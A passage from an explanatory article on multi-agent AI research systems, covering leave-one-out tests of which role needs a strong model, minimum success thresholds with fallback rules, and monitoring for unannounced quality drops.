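The small coordinators tested by Cai and colleagues did much worse than a large one, but they had no special training, and their workers saw only narrow sub-questions. In the Sakana systems, by contrast, the workers included GPT-5, which could solve many of the problems alone, and most of those problems were self-contained. A small coordinator may be enough to choose between capable models but less suitable for a long search that it has to plan itself.

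### Testing one role at a time

A team can use the following procedure to find out which roles need a strong model.

1. Collect a fixed set of realistic tasks with known answers, plus a separate set containing misleading documents.
2. Record the exact model versions, instructions, settings, tools and retry rules. Jiang and colleagues keep such a record for every task, along with the prices at the time.
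3. Run the normal system several times to see how much its score varies.
4. Downgrade one role at a time, using the model that would really replace it, and run each version equally often. Treat agents that share a role, such as the three search workers, as one.
5. Rank the losses by role, with a confidence interval for each.
6. Spend money on the role with the largest loss, and try cheaper models in the others.
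7. Set the lowest acceptable success rate, and approve a model for the critical role only if the system clearly stays above it.
8. If no approved model is available for that role, stop the run.
9. Repeat the test after any change to a model, an instruction or the surrounding software.

Steps 3 to 5 are the leave-one-out method described earlier. If the team extended the earlier invented test of the research assistant's coordinator to the other roles, again replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-OSS-120B, the results might look like this:

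| Version | Success | Loss (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in every role | 63% | – |
| Weaker coordinator | 42% | 21 points (15 to 27) |
| Weaker search workers | 59% | 4 points (−2 to 10) |
| Weaker report writer | 62% | 1 point (−5 to 7) |

The coordinator is clearly the critical role. The test can't show whether the workers matter more than the writer, or whether downgrading the workers does any harm.

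Cost is another reason to keep the strong coordinator. Suppose the three workers together cost six times as much as the coordinator, the weaker model costs a tenth as much per task, and the writer's cost is negligible. Downgrading the workers then saves 77% of the total and loses an estimated 4 points, whereas downgrading the coordinator saves 13% and loses 21 points. The real savings could be smaller, because a weaker model may use more tokens to do the same job.

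### Setting a minimum and stopping below it

The lowest acceptable success rate depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. Let *b* be the benefit of a right answer and *c* the harm from a wrong one, and suppose that stopping does neither good nor harm. Answering is better than stopping only if the success rate *s* satisfies

*s* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the minimum success rate is 50%. The research assistant exceeds this with its usual models but not with the weaker coordinator. The minimum rises to 75% if a wrong answer does three times as much harm. The assistant then shouldn't answer without a further check, even with GPT-5.4 in every role. The formula treats every failure as a wrong answer, so it is too strict for a system whose failures are often visible.

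Suppose the minimum success rate is 50% and a cheaper coordinator achieves 58%, with a confidence interval of 52% to 64%. The team can approve it as a fallback because the whole interval is above the minimum. Another coordinator achieves 54%, but its interval of 48% to 60% extends below the minimum, so it needs more testing before the team can rely on it. GPT-OSS-120B, at 42%, is below the minimum. If GPT-5.4 and the approved fallback are both unavailable, the software should save the reports collected so far, stop, and tell the user why.

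The team should also test the combinations of models it would run during a real outage. If every agent uses the same provider, an outage would mean replacing all of their models at once. A fallback coordinator that works well with the usual workers might fall below the minimum with weaker ones.

Even a supporting role may need a more capable model than the team expects. After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic had two of its models review the faulty code changes, along with the code they needed for context. Opus 4.7 found the bug that deleted earlier reasoning, but Opus 4.6, its immediate predecessor, didn't.

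### Monitoring the system in use

A team can retest after a change only if it knows about the change. A bug in the provider's serving system doesn't alter the model's name or version, so the team also has to run some of the test tasks regularly.

Such tests can catch a large, permanent loss quickly. Suppose the research assistant's usual success rate is known to be 63%, and an unannounced change makes its coordinator as weak as GPT-OSS-120B, lowering success to 42%. About 40 independent test tasks, or two days of testing at 20 a day, would give an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level.

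Intermittent problems are much harder to catch. If 16% of runs get the weakened coordinator, the average success rate falls by 3.4 points, and detecting that takes about 1,600 tests, or nearly three months. If 0.8% of runs are affected, detecting the problem takes about 650,000 tests. This helps explain how a bug that was serious for some users could go unnoticed in a provider's evaluations.

Other signals can reveal a problem sooner. After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters and planned to run quality checks continuously on the systems that serve users. The 2026 bug that deleted earlier reasoning also seems to have made users reach their usage limits faster, because the system could no longer reuse as much stored input. A team could therefore watch for sudden changes in the cost per task and in the number of search rounds and repeated tool calls. Such changes can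 prompt a larger test, though they don't prove that quality has fallen.

User complaints were the first warning in both sets of incidents. In 2025, Anthropic couldn't easily connect the complaints to particular changes, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations. The research assistant could let users mark an answer as wrong and, with their permission, save the full run and the version of every agent. If complaints rose after one agent changed, the team would know which role to test first.
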